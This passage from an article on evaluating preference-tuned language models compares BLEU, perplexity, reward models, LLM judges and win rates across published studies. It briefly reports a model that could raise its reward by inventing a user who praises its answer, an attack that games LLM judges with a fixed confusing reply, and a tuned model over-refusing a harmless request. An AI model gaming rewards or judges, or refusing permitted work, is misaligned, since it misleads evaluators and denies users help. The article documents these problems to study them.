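Overlap suits their task better than it suits open-ended chat. Each question comes from a passage in the document, and Lyu and colleagues found that, on questions about a given text, ROUGE agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other. But a larger language model wrote both the training answers and the references, so high overlap shows that the tuned model answers like the larger one. That is evidence of alignment with the document only if the larger model interpreted the document correctly.

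### Whether BLEU measures fluency

A more specific reason researchers use BLEU is that they worry tuning will damage the text. In their RRHF experiments, Yuan and colleagues cut off any response in which the model began to write the user's next turn, because the model could otherwise have earned a higher reward by inventing a user who praised the answer as harmless.

Song and colleagues add an SFT loss on the chosen responses to protect text quality, and use BLEU to check whether it works. Without that loss, BLEU fell from 21.5 to 9.9, while the reward-model score only fell from 55.4 to 53.3. But the SFT loss trains the model to reproduce the chosen responses, so removing it should reduce overlap with them even if the text remains just as fluent.

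Shorter answers could have a similar effect. BLEU's brevity penalty halves a model's score when its answers shrink to 59% of the reference length (a reference-to-answer length ratio of $1+\ln 2 \approx 1.69$), even if *n*-gram precision stays the same.

BLEU doesn't measure fluency, because two equally fluent answers can get very different scores if they recommend different things. Fang and colleagues give an example where a user asks how to make an omelette, and the chosen response asks whether the user wants a typical omelette or something completely different. A clear recipe would share few phrases with that question and get a BLEU score near zero. Fang and colleagues treat this chosen response as noise because their reward model gives it a negative score, and they leave such responses out of their SFT loss. But their BLEU evaluation seems to use the full test set, including any equally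 doubtful references.

Even experts writing about the same document can produce texts with little overlap. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI-assisted peer review, compared different reviewers' reviews of the same research papers and found BERTScores of about 12 to 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. The low scores probably reflect differences in what the reviewers chose to discuss rather than poor English.

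BLEU drops when text is garbled, because scrambling an answer breaks up the word sequences it shares with the reference. A sudden drop is therefore a reason to look at the outputs, but shorter answers or different advice can cause the same drop. Reading twenty responses would usually reveal the cause.

The RRHF study measures fluency without a reference, using *perplexity*, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens,

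$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Yuan and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Chosen responses had a perplexity of 21 and rejected ones 121, although their average rewards were close, at −1.24 and −1.48.

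Perplexity also revealed a change that the reward score did not. When the researchers tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta, its reward rose from −1.89 to −1.34 while its perplexity rose from 21 to 67. They suggest that perplexity rose because LLaMA had not already been trained to follow instructions. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA with such training, hardly changed in perplexity (14.3 before tuning and 14.8 after).

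Lower perplexity doesn't always mean better text, since a bland or repetitive answer is easy to predict. Alpaca's answers had lower perplexity than the chosen responses even before tuning. Perplexity signals broken text more directly than BLEU does, but it can't rank models that all write readable English.

### Distrust of automatic judges

No study in the table says it chose BLEU because a fixed formula avoids the known biases of LLM judges. The doubts the studies express are about reward models. Song and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both warn that reward models may distort human preferences, and both respond by adding an LLM judge and human raters.

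Janiak and colleagues tested their judge, Llama-3.1-70B, directly against human experts. The experts compared 1,920 responses with gold answers, using the same criteria as the judge, and labelled each response better, worse or equivalent. The judge agreed with them 81.0% of the time overall, 98.4% on safety but only 63.2% on conciseness. Such a test shows which of the judge's verdicts to trust, whereas adding a BLEU score would only introduce another metric with its own weaknesses.

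### A template to resemble or an opponent to beat

BLEU measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the chosen response, so an exact copy scores highest. A win rate measures how often people or a judge prefer the model's answer to the chosen response. Janiak and colleagues use the win-or-tie rate, which is the share of answers that the judge considers at least as good as the gold answer.

| Answer | BLEU | Win rate (a tie counts as half) | Win-or-tie rate |
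|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the chosen response | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Different wording, always preferred | Near 0 | 100% | 100% |
| One crucial word changed, always judged worse | High | 0% | 0% |

A model can't get both the maximum BLEU score and a win rate above 50% against the same reference response. Under the win-or-tie rate, a copy of the reference and an improvement on it can score equally well, so the metric neither penalises nor detects improvement.

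In Song and colleagues' main results, a model scores higher the more closely its output resembles the chosen response, while in their GPT-4 and human evaluations it scores higher when its output is judged better than the chosen response. In the RRHF study, human raters preferred the tuned model's answer to the chosen response in 59 comparisons, called 30 a tie and preferred the chosen response in 11. BLEU would have penalised the differences that led raters to prefer the model's answer in those 59 comparisons.

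A poor chosen response distorts win rates against it less than it distorts BLEU scores that use it as the reference. Badrinath and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for the worst swear words and the chosen response is a rant about human stupidity. Any sensible reply beats the rant, so every method's win rate is slightly inflated. BLEU would give the highest score to a model that produced a similar rant. They also found that a toxicity classifier rated 22.2% of chosen responses as less safe than their rejected counterparts. Many of these differences may be trivial, since the threshold for counting a difference was only 0.001 and fewer than 5% of the responses were classed as unsafe.

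Using a reference response as the opponent can also bias the scores. In two of Janiak and colleagues' safety tests, Llama-3.1-70B wrote the gold answers, people corrected them, and the same model judged the comparisons. If the judge favours its own style, every tuned model's score will be too low. The ranking may still be right, unless some tuned models write more like Llama-3.1-70B than others.

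### How the DPO study checked GPT-4 against people

Rafailov and colleagues based their win rates on GPT-4's verdicts, so they compared those verdicts with human ones. They used summaries of Reddit posts and tested a DPO model, an SFT model and a PPO model with more random output against the same opponent, the PPO model set to produce its most likely output. PPO is the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for this task. The three win rates were very different, which matters because a judge may recognise a bad summary but fail to distinguish two good ones.

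The researchers assigned two people to each of 150 comparisons for the DPO model and 100 for the more random PPO model, which produced 275 and 200 judgments respectively. One person judged each of 125 comparisons for the SFT model. The researchers dropped ties, which made up about 1% of the judgments, then computed how often GPT-4 agreed with a person and, where two people had judged the same pair, how often those two agreed. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

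This is good evidence for the summary results, though 150 comparisons give only a rough agreement rate. A rate of 70%, for example, would have a margin of error of about seven points. The check did not cover dialogue, where GPT-4 compared the models' answers with chosen responses, so those win rates depend on GPT-4 being as reliable on dialogue as on summaries.

Matching human agreement is also a low standard when people disagree a lot. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* calls GPT-4 a reasonable surrogate because it agreed with paid annotators at least about as well as they agreed with one another. Its agreement with individual annotators was only 0.22, evidently on a scale where 0 is chance. Such a judge can serve as one more annotator, but its verdict on any single pair is weak evidence.

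The judge's instructions also affect what a win rate measures. *β-DPO* asks GPT-4 which of two summaries, shown in random order, better covers a post's most important points, and has it write a one-sentence comparison before its verdict. A judge with these instructions could prefer a complete but awkwardly written summary, so the win rate doesn't measure fluency either.

### The argument that only win rate counts

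Zhang and Ranganath go further and prove that, under two conditions, a form of win rate is the only possible evaluation. In their setup, a model and a rival answer each prompt $x$ from a chosen distribution with $y$ and $y_0$. People or a judge prefer $y$ with probability $p(y\succ y_0\mid x)$. An evaluation $\phi$ takes the prompt distribution, the model, its rival and the preference probabilities, and returns one number for the model.

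The first condition, *preference-consistency*, covers the simplest case of one prompt $x$, one possible answer $y$ and one possible rival answer $y_0$. The score must then equal $h\big(p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)$, where $h$ is a strictly increasing function, so a more strongly preferred answer must get a higher score.

The second, *prevalence-consistency*, concerns mixtures. If a model behaves like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times A's score plus 0.3 times B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of rivals.

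The result follows by breaking everything down into simple cases. Any distribution of prompts is a mixture of single prompts, and any model's behaviour on a prompt is a mixture of single answers. The same is true of the rival. Applying the second condition to each mixture turns the score into a weighted average over single cases, and the first condition fixes the value of each case. This gives

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[h\big(p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

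If $h$ leaves probabilities unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Conversely, every score of this form meets both conditions.

BLEU, computed for each response and then averaged, meets the second condition but fails the first, because it is not an increasing function of preference probability. An exact copy of the chosen response has a preference probability of 0.5 and a BLEU score of 1, while a differently worded improvement might have a preference probability of 0.9 and a BLEU score near 0.

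The reward margin that Zou and colleagues report fails the second condition. It measures how much tuning has raised the log-probability of a stored chosen response relative to a stored rejected one. They interpret a larger margin as a sign of fewer harmful outputs, but a tuned model may rarely write either response. For a similar reason, the DPO loss can improve while the win rate falls, so Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by something other than the loss. Vajda and colleagues chose their checkpoints by DPO loss on held-out pairs.

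Average reward qualifies only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, with $h$ as the log-odds function, the score is the evaluated model's average reward minus the rival's. Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time, but real preferences need not fit this pattern.

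The mixture condition also excludes some measures that a team may reasonably want, such as measures of variety. Two models that each always give a different fixed answer have no variety, but a mixture of them has some, so the mixture's variety isn't the average of theirs. The theorem covers only evaluations based on preference data alone, so it doesn't rule out checking a date or a dose against a trusted reference.

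The choice of $h$ is open, and it can change the ranking. Suppose people prefer each of model A's answers to a rival's with probability 60%. For model B, that probability is 95% for half its answers and 30% for the rest. Model B has the higher ordinary win rate, 62.5% against 60%. But if $h$ is the logarithm, which penalises answers that usually lose, model A scores higher (−0.51 against −0.63).

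The choice of rival can change the ranking too, even if Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Suppose one model's answers always have a reward of 1, while another's have a reward of 3 half the time and −1 otherwise. Against a rival with a reward of 0, the steady model wins 73% of the time and the uneven one 61%. Against a rival with a reward of 3, the steady model wins 12% and the uneven one 26%. Zhang and Ranganath state that the user must choose the prompts and the rival, so a team that reports a win rate needs to report both.

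They also take the judge's preferences as given. They trained a judge for each dataset, used it to relabel the training pairs, and then used it again to compute win rates. This suits a comparison of training methods because the judge is right by definition in this setup, although no judge is in practice.

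## How the metric changes which method looks best

Most preference-tuning papers rank several methods in one table, and readers take the top scorer as the best. If the table contains two metrics, each may have a different top scorer. This happens in the main results of Song and colleagues, which are detailed enough to trace why the rankings differ.

### Six tuning methods and two rankings

Song and colleagues tuned the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on HH-RLHF in six ways: SFT on the chosen responses, reinforcement learning against a reward model (RLHF), Chain of Hindsight (CoH), DPO, RRHF and their own method, PRO. CoH trains on good and bad responses together, with keywords that mark which is which. The table gives BLEU against the chosen responses and the average reward-model score, both out of 100.

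| Method | BLEU, all prompts | Reward, all prompts | BLEU, harmlessness | Reward, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21.80 | 48.83 | 15.07 | 55.96 |
| RLHF | 21.19 | 48.93 | 14.54 | 55.05 |
| CoH | 24.06 | 45.00 | 13.34 | 45.47 |
| DPO | 22.62 | 52.75 | 16.29 | 54.43 |
| RRHF | 20.91 | 52.25 | 13.49 | 53.98 |
| PRO | 21.54 | 55.35 | 12.05 | 62.96 |

Across all prompts, CoH has the highest BLEU and the lowest reward. PRO has the highest reward but comes fourth on BLEU. The six methods form 15 pairs, and in 10 of them the method with the higher BLEU has the lower reward.

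Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. If $d_i$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 48}{6\times 35} \approx -0.37$$

We calculated this correlation and the others below from the published scores. With only six methods, a correlation would have to reach about ±0.89 to be statistically significant, so −0.37 doesn't show that BLEU and reward generally conflict. It also depends heavily on CoH, since the correlation for the other five methods is +0.10. Still, each column has a different top method.

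On the harmlessness prompts, PRO has the lowest BLEU and the highest reward. The correlation between BLEU and reward is −0.03 across all six methods and +0.70 without PRO. Song and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness because it depends mostly on politeness and style. A model that declined politely in its own words could get PRO's scores, since good refusals score badly on overlap. A model that gave short, evasive replies could also get them, and neither BLEU nor reward distinguishes the two.

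The same study also scored five models without tuning them on HH-RLHF: LLaMA itself, Curie, Alpaca, ChatGLM and ChatGPT. BLEU and reward rank these five identically, from LLaMA (13.1 and 38.9) up to ChatGPT (22.6 and 68.5). Their abilities differ so widely that even overlap can rank them. Overlap is less reliable for comparing a tuned model with an untuned one. CoH's reward is 23 points lower than ChatGPT's, but its BLEU is higher, probably because training on HH-RLHF taught it the style of the chosen responses.

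The disagreement also depends on the training data. When the researchers added a ChatGPT response to each training example, PRO came first on reward and second on BLEU, behind CoH. Excluding CoH, the correlation between the two metrics was +0.80.

### Was the reward model right?

A reward model can also be wrong, and in one of Song and colleagues' experiments BLEU seems to have been the better indicator of a failure. They removed PRO's SFT loss and a weighting that softens the penalty on rejected responses that are nearly as good as the chosen one. For the version trained with extra responses from Alpaca, BLEU on the harmlessness prompts fell to 0.5, which suggests badly damaged text. Its reward there was still 55.9, ten points above CoH's in the table. On the helpfulness prompts, the same model's reward was about 23, well below that of untuned LLaMA. Broken text is unhelpful but rarely harmful,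 which may be why the reward model scored it low only on the helpfulness prompts.

GPT-4 and three human annotators compared PRO's responses with the chosen responses, and the results look less uniform when split by type of prompt. The three helpfulness sets come from different stages of data collection.

| Prompts | GPT-4 prefers PRO / chosen response | People prefer PRO / chosen response |
|---|---|---|
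| Harmlessness | 60% / 35% | 20% / 25% |
| Helpfulness, base | 77.5% / 22.5% | 20% / 20% |
| Helpfulness, online | 27.5% / 60% | 20% / 30% |
| Helpfulness, rejection sampling | 55% / 45% | 30% / 10% |
| Average | 55% / 41% | 22.5% / 21.25% |

Song and colleagues' claim that both humans and GPT-4 significantly favour PRO fits GPT-4's average but not the human one. The human figures for each set are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 prompts per set. If so, people preferred PRO 18 times and the chosen response 17 times, and called the other 45 comparisons ties. On harmlessness, where PRO's reward was highest, people preferred the chosen response slightly more often than PRO's.

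Neither test compares PRO with CoH, DPO or any other tuned model. The human results suggest that PRO's responses are about as good as the chosen ones, but they can't show whether people would rank the six methods as the reward model does. Annotators would have needed to compare PRO's responses directly with a rival method's to test that.

### Equal BLEU scores and a clear preference

BLEU hardly changed in the experiments by Zou and colleagues. They tuned 15 models by combining five losses with three ways of using rejected responses. On HH-RLHF, BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 1) was 0.220 before tuning and between 0.221 and 0.232 afterwards. Models tuned with their own method, HPS, scored around 0.231, much like the others, and the researchers concluded that HPS does not affect the quality of preferred content.

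Equal BLEU scores are evidence of equal quality only if a real change in quality would have changed BLEU, and the study's other measurements suggest that it might not have. The judge in the table is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The human ratings cover 30 prompts, half of them from a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Model | BLEU | Reward | Judge prefers DPO with HPS / this model | Human rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
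| DPO with HPS | 0.232 | 0.430 | – | 3.93 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.230 | 0.431 | 58.7% / 13.6% | 3.82 |
| DPO on full rankings | 0.230 | 0.430 | 57.6% / 13.9% | 3.69 |
| SFT | 0.220 | 0.425 | 63.9% / 13.2% | 3.63 |

The judge preferred HPS to ordinary pairwise DPO more than four times as often as the reverse, yet their BLEU scores differ by only 0.002. If BLEU misses an improvement that large, it would probably miss a decline of the same size. It could have detected severe damage, such as the collapse in PRO without its SFT loss and weighting. The stable scores show only that HPS didn't severely damage the text, not that quality was unchanged.

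Keeping the best of five responses on each metric may also have hidden some differences. Suppose one model writes a good response 50% of the time and another 80%. The chance of at least one good response in five is $1-0.5^5 = 97\%$ for the first model and $1-0.2^5 = 99.97\%$ for the second, so a 30-point gap shrinks to about three.

The reward model's scores also didn't reflect the judge's preference. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ordinary DPO even scored higher than HPS, at 0.417 to 0.407, while the judge preferred HPS by 56.1% to 11.2%. Both had a BLEU score of 0.306.

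BLEU and reward conflict most clearly for models tested on a dataset they were not tuned on. For the 15 models tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on HH-RLHF, the correlation between BLEU and reward is about −0.75. The model with the highest BLEU (0.275) has a reward of 0.435, and the one with the lowest BLEU (0.181) ties for the highest reward, 0.449. Tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF may have raised rewards while moving the responses' wording away from HH-RLHF's reference responses. The 15 models share a base model and their rewards span only 0.016, so the correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

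### Answers grounded in a document

Overlap and win rate agree better in the work of Padhi and colleagues, who tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on questions and answers generated from two documents, IBM's guide to business conduct and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Some versions also used retrieval, which adds a relevant passage from the document to the prompt. Each version's win rate is an average over comparisons with every other version.

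| Version | BLEU, IBM guide | Win rate, IBM guide | BLEU, Declaration | Win rate, Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the raw document, with retrieval | 26.1 | 0.524 | 22.9 | 0.497 |
| SFT, with retrieval | 32.7 | 0.389 | 31.3 | 0.492 |
| SFT then DPO, with retrieval | 32.7 | 0.390 | 31.2 | 0.478 |
| SFT, no retrieval | 36.7 | 0.603 | 35.6 | 0.649 |
| SFT then DPO, no retrieval | 38.5 | 0.615 | 35.7 | 0.640 |

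For both documents, the two versions with the highest BLEU also have the highest win rates, and the rank correlation is +0.60. One reason is that the source passage allows few different good answers. A typical question is whether an employee who learns of a planned takeover may buy shares in the target company before the announcement. Any good answer says no and mentions inside information. The SFT and DPO versions begin their answers to this question in almost the same words.

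The two metrics should often agree if both measure faithfulness to the same text. An answer that overlaps heavily with a reference drawn from a passage tends to follow that passage, and the LLM judge was told to assess faithfulness and relevance to the values in the context.

The version trained on the raw document is the exception. It has the lowest BLEU for both documents, but on the IBM guide its win rate is well above those of the other two versions with retrieval. It was never trained on the larger model's answers, so it had less chance to learn their style, which may have lowered its BLEU score.

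The agreement may not extend beyond the document. Padhi and colleagues tried the model tuned on the Declaration with prompts from HH-RLHF. When asked for an impression of Donald Trump, it said it couldn't do impressions, while the original model wrote one. Neither metric could reveal this kind of over-refusal in a test built from questions about human rights.

### Tuning a translator towards one metric

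Overlap with reference responses suits translation better than chat. But even in translation, tuning towards one metric can lower another, as Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues found in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024).

The researchers started with a 13-billion-parameter translation model and collected three translations of each training sentence, one each from the model, GPT-4 and a human translator. The neural metric xCOMET-QE scored the translations without a reference. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. They then compared SFT on the chosen translations with CPO (contrastive preference optimisation), which combines an SFT loss with a form of DPO that needs no reference policy.

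The table shows results for translation out of English. CometKiwi is another neural metric, and chrF measures overlap in short runs of characters.

| Model | xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| SFT | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO without human translations | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO with only the model's own translations | 92.69 | 82.91 | 49.02 |

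CPO scores highest on both neural metrics but below the untuned model on chrF. Neural metrics are usually trained on similar data, so their agreement is weaker support for CPO than it looks. When the researchers picked the training pairs with CometKiwi instead, CPO scored higher than SFT on CometKiwi (83.64 to 81.93) but lower on xCOMET-QE (92.19 to 92.44). In both experiments, CPO did best on the metric used to select its training data.

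The reversal on chrF depends on the training pairs. When the candidates include no human translations, CPO beats SFT on both xCOMET-QE and chrF. When they are all the model's own translations, most of the drop in chrF disappears. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that translations from a single system are similar in style, so choosing between them changes the wording less.

Selecting pairs by chrF itself gave worse results. The human translation was always the chosen response because it matches itself perfectly. CPO then lowered chrF from 49.49 to 42.50 and also lowered both neural scores. The study includes no human ratings, so it can't establish which model translates best. But it does show that a gain on the metric used for tuning needs to be checked with a metric that wasn't used for tuning.

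### What distorts a win rate

A judge's bias towards one answer position can reverse a ranking. In Padhi and colleagues' tests on the Declaration, the SFT version won 55.9% of comparisons with the DPO version when its answer came first, but the DPO version won 52.9% when its own answer came first.

Because of length bias, a tuning method can also raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports both rates and describes the length-controlled one as a way to encourage concise, effective answers.

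Correcting win rate for response length can change which method ranks first. In one experiment in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), ORPO led DPO on length-controlled win rate, 24.1% to 23.4%, but DPO led on raw win rate, 20.0% to 17.8%, and on Arena-Hard. The standard errors are about one point, so these small gaps don't establish that either method is better. A paper that reported only one of these metrics could still present the leader on that metric as the better method.

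Length control doesn't fix every weakness. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt, written to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. Because the reply was short, length control raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 76.9% to 86.5%. The best verified real model at the time had a length-controlled win rate of 57.5%. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

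This was a deliberate attack on a GPT-4 model from 2023, and replies that only praised their own quality won less than 1% of comparisons. Tuning is unlikely to produce such a reply by accident. Still, giving the same output for every input can inflate a win rate as well as a BLEU score, as Caglayan and colleagues had already shown for BLEU with a single stock caption. Anyone who read a few of the replies would notice the problem immediately.

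Style is harder to correct for. Zheng, Pang and colleagues cite earlier findings that it affects win rates, usually without anyone intending to cheat. If tuning teaches a model to use more headings and the judge tends to pick answers with headings, the model's win rate can rise even if its advice doesn't improve. A length correction removes this effect only to the extent that the formatting also makes answers longer.

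### When the methods hardly differ

A metric can also rank one method first when the methods perform about equally well. In a study first released in 2025, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight tuning methods under a common protocol. They started each method from an SFT model and searched separately for its best learning rate and $\beta$, which controls the strength of the preference signal. Many previously reported advantages over DPO disappeared, and the researchers concluded that the methods perform similarly to DPO or worse.

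On summaries of Reddit posts, the eight win rates ranged from 87.2% to 92.6%. Adjusting $\beta$ alone had raised the win rate of one method, ASFT, by 43.4 points, eight times that range. Researchers who tuned their own method carefully and left a rival at its default setting could therefore report a large win that came from the settings.

Some differences between methods held across metrics. Four of the methods, including DPO, use only the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The other four push the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the first group did better on all three benchmark scores. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this split gave the largest difference, for a *p*-value of $1/70 \approx 0.014$. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the results were mixed.

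Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, similarly found no winner in mathematics. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. No variant was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO came closest, with a gain of 4.1 percentage points.

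These results measure accuracy, not preference, but they show that the ranking of methods can change even when each question has one correct answer. At 1.5 billion parameters, the method SimPO came last of five on GSM8K but second on MATH, a harder test on which all five scored within 0.54 points of each other. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first on GSM8K, scoring 85.8% against 76.4% for SFT.

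Much of that last gap seems to come from formatting. GSM8K's strict scoring counts a correct number only if it is in the expected format, while a more flexible rule extracts a number from the text. Li reports that SimPO's strict score was 4.9 points above its flexible one, and that SFT lost 3.9 points to answers in the wrong format. Under the flexible rule, SimPO would therefore score about 80.9% and SFT about 80.3%, reducing SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to 0.6. One untuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under one rule and 62.9% under the other.

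Researchers also use such scores to decide which methods to study further. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO with four alternatives on writing Amazon reviews. The alternatives did not consistently beat DPO, and some did noticeably worse on ROUGE-L and METEOR (another overlap metric), so the study used DPO in all its later experiments. Overlap is easier to defend for this task than for chat, because the aim is to write as a particular customer would. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), two of those alternatives, CPO and KTO, also failed to beat DPO on win rates, so using a judge instead of overlap might well have led to the same choice.

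### What a reader needs to detect a reversal

Song and colleagues report BLEU and reward for every method and every set of prompts, so readers can see that CoH and PRO swap places when the metric changes, and that PRO's low BLEU comes mainly from the harmlessness prompts. Reporting only the totals for their own method and the strongest rival would have hidden this pattern. A paper that uses several metrics should report all of them for every method, broken down by type of prompt, with harmful requests kept separate.

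All the metrics should also score the same responses. The same table should include the average lengths of the responses and the references, because BLEU's brevity penalty and a judge's bias toward long answers can shift a ranking in opposite directions.

To show that one method is better than another, a win rate should come from comparing their answers directly, with each pair judged in both orders and ties reported. A test against the chosen responses can show that a method is good without showing that it is better than the other methods. If there are no ties, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points for 80 comparisons and about four points for 500.

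Readers also need to know how much scores vary between training runs. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* gives typical standard errors of 1 to 2 points for its benchmark scores. If the errors of two methods are independent, the gap between their scores has a standard error of roughly 1.4 to 2.8 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better. Repeating a run with a new random seed helps only if the seed changes the run, and Li found that a software fault had made supposedly different runs identical. With the fault fixed, DPO's accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of about two points.

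*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to select training pairs for DPO, comes close to this standard. It releases its code, settings, random seeds and exact judge prompts, and reports means and variances over several runs. The settings should include how much effort went into tuning each rival method, given how much $\beta$ alone can change a win rate.

The models' responses are the most useful thing to publish. With CoH's and PRO's answers to the harmlessness prompts, anyone could check whether PRO was refusing politely, dodging the question or writing nonsense, and could rescore both models with a metric the original researchers hadn't considered.

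## What models learn when overlap is the training reward

The comparisons so far used overlap to rank models trained in other ways. Training a model directly on overlap is a more demanding test because it makes high-scoring answers more common, whether or not they are good. A study of human votes covers only answers that models tend to write, so a metric can agree with those votes and still give high scores to strange answers that rarely occur. A model trained on BLEU should produce more stock phrases if those are mainly what BLEU rewards. If the model gets better at following instructions, BLEU must have favored the better answers among those the model sampled.

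### Early attempts with BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU scores a finished text, and changing one word either makes the score jump or leaves it unchanged, so it gives no useful gradient for training. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues tried it on news headlines, German-to-English translation and image captions in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, samples a text from the model, scores it, and makes its words more likely if the score is above average and less likely if it is below. It never produced a usable result when it started from an untrained model. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, there are about $10^{40}$ possible ten-word headlines, and almost all of them share few or no words with the reference.

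MIXER begins with ordinary next-word training, then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each text and gradually extends it back to the beginning. Compared with next-word training alone, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.7 to 20.7 on translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 on captions. On headlines it raised ROUGE-2, here the share of the reference's word pairs that also appear in the output, from 13.0 to 16.2.

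Training a model to raise one overlap metric could lower another. Training the headline model on BLEU raised both BLEU and ROUGE-2, but training it on ROUGE-2 cut BLEU from 8.2 to 5.8. One likely reason is that this version of ROUGE-2 measures only recall, so extra words don't lower the score, but they do lower the precision that BLEU measures.

Translation researchers also used minimum risk training, which, as Chang and colleagues describe it, directly minimises the expected loss on a task. With BLEU as the measure and $r$ as the reference, the quantity to minimise is

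$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big(1-\mathrm{BLEU}(y,r)\big)$$

Unlike minimum Bayes risk decoding, this changes the model itself, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.

Training a model to maximise overlap can raise its score without improving its text. The survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) describes a summarisation model trained on ROUGE that scored higher on ROUGE than ordinary models but wrote less readable summaries. Combining the ROUGE reward with next-word training produced more readable summaries, which still scored higher on ROUGE than those from next-word training alone. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred summaries optimised for a learned reward model to summaries optimised for ROUGE.

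### How BLEUBERI trains a model

Chang and colleagues returned to the idea with much stronger models. Having found that BLEU agreed with Chatbot Arena users about as often as a reward model did, they used it to train chat models in four steps:

1. Collect 50,000 prompts from Tulu 3, mostly writing tasks, and use the stored responses as references. No prompt or response exceeds 512 tokens.
2. Have the untuned model answer every prompt, compute BLEU for each answer, and keep the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores.
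3. Sample eight answers to each of these prompts from the model in training, and score each answer with BLEU against the reference.
4. Raise the probability of answers that score above the average of their group of eight, and lower the probability of the rest.

The last step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores, the update weights that answer by

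$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Suppose the scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.15. Their mean is 0.06 and their standard deviation is 0.038, so the highest-scoring answer gets a weight of +2.4 and the lowest-scoring answer gets −1.1. A BLEU of 0.15 would be very poor for a translation system, but the weights depend only on relative differences within the group, so multiplying all eight scores by ten would leave the weights unchanged.

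The researchers ran the same procedure with an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of BLEU, and with random numbers as rewards. They also trained models by SFT on the same 5,000 references. GPT-4.1-mini judged the models' answers on MT-Bench, two versions of Arena-Hard, and WildBench, a set of complex requests from real users. The table gives the average of the four scores.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
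|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward raised its average score by more than ten points, to within 1.3 points of the same model trained with a reward model. That gap comes entirely from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. On each of the other three benchmarks, the two trained models differed by at most 0.6 points. Random rewards barely changed the 7B model and made the 3B model worse, so the gains came from information in the BLEU scores and not from GRPO alone.

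Whether BLEU beats SFT depends on how long SFT runs. SFT makes about 156 updates in one pass over the 5,000 references, whereas GRPO made 1,250. When SFT also made 1,250 updates, it scored higher than BLEU on both Qwen models and about the same on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair. But SFT uses the same references and doesn't have to generate and score 40,000 answers, so these averages give little reason to prefer the BLEU reward to a longer SFT run.

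### The choice of prompts and references

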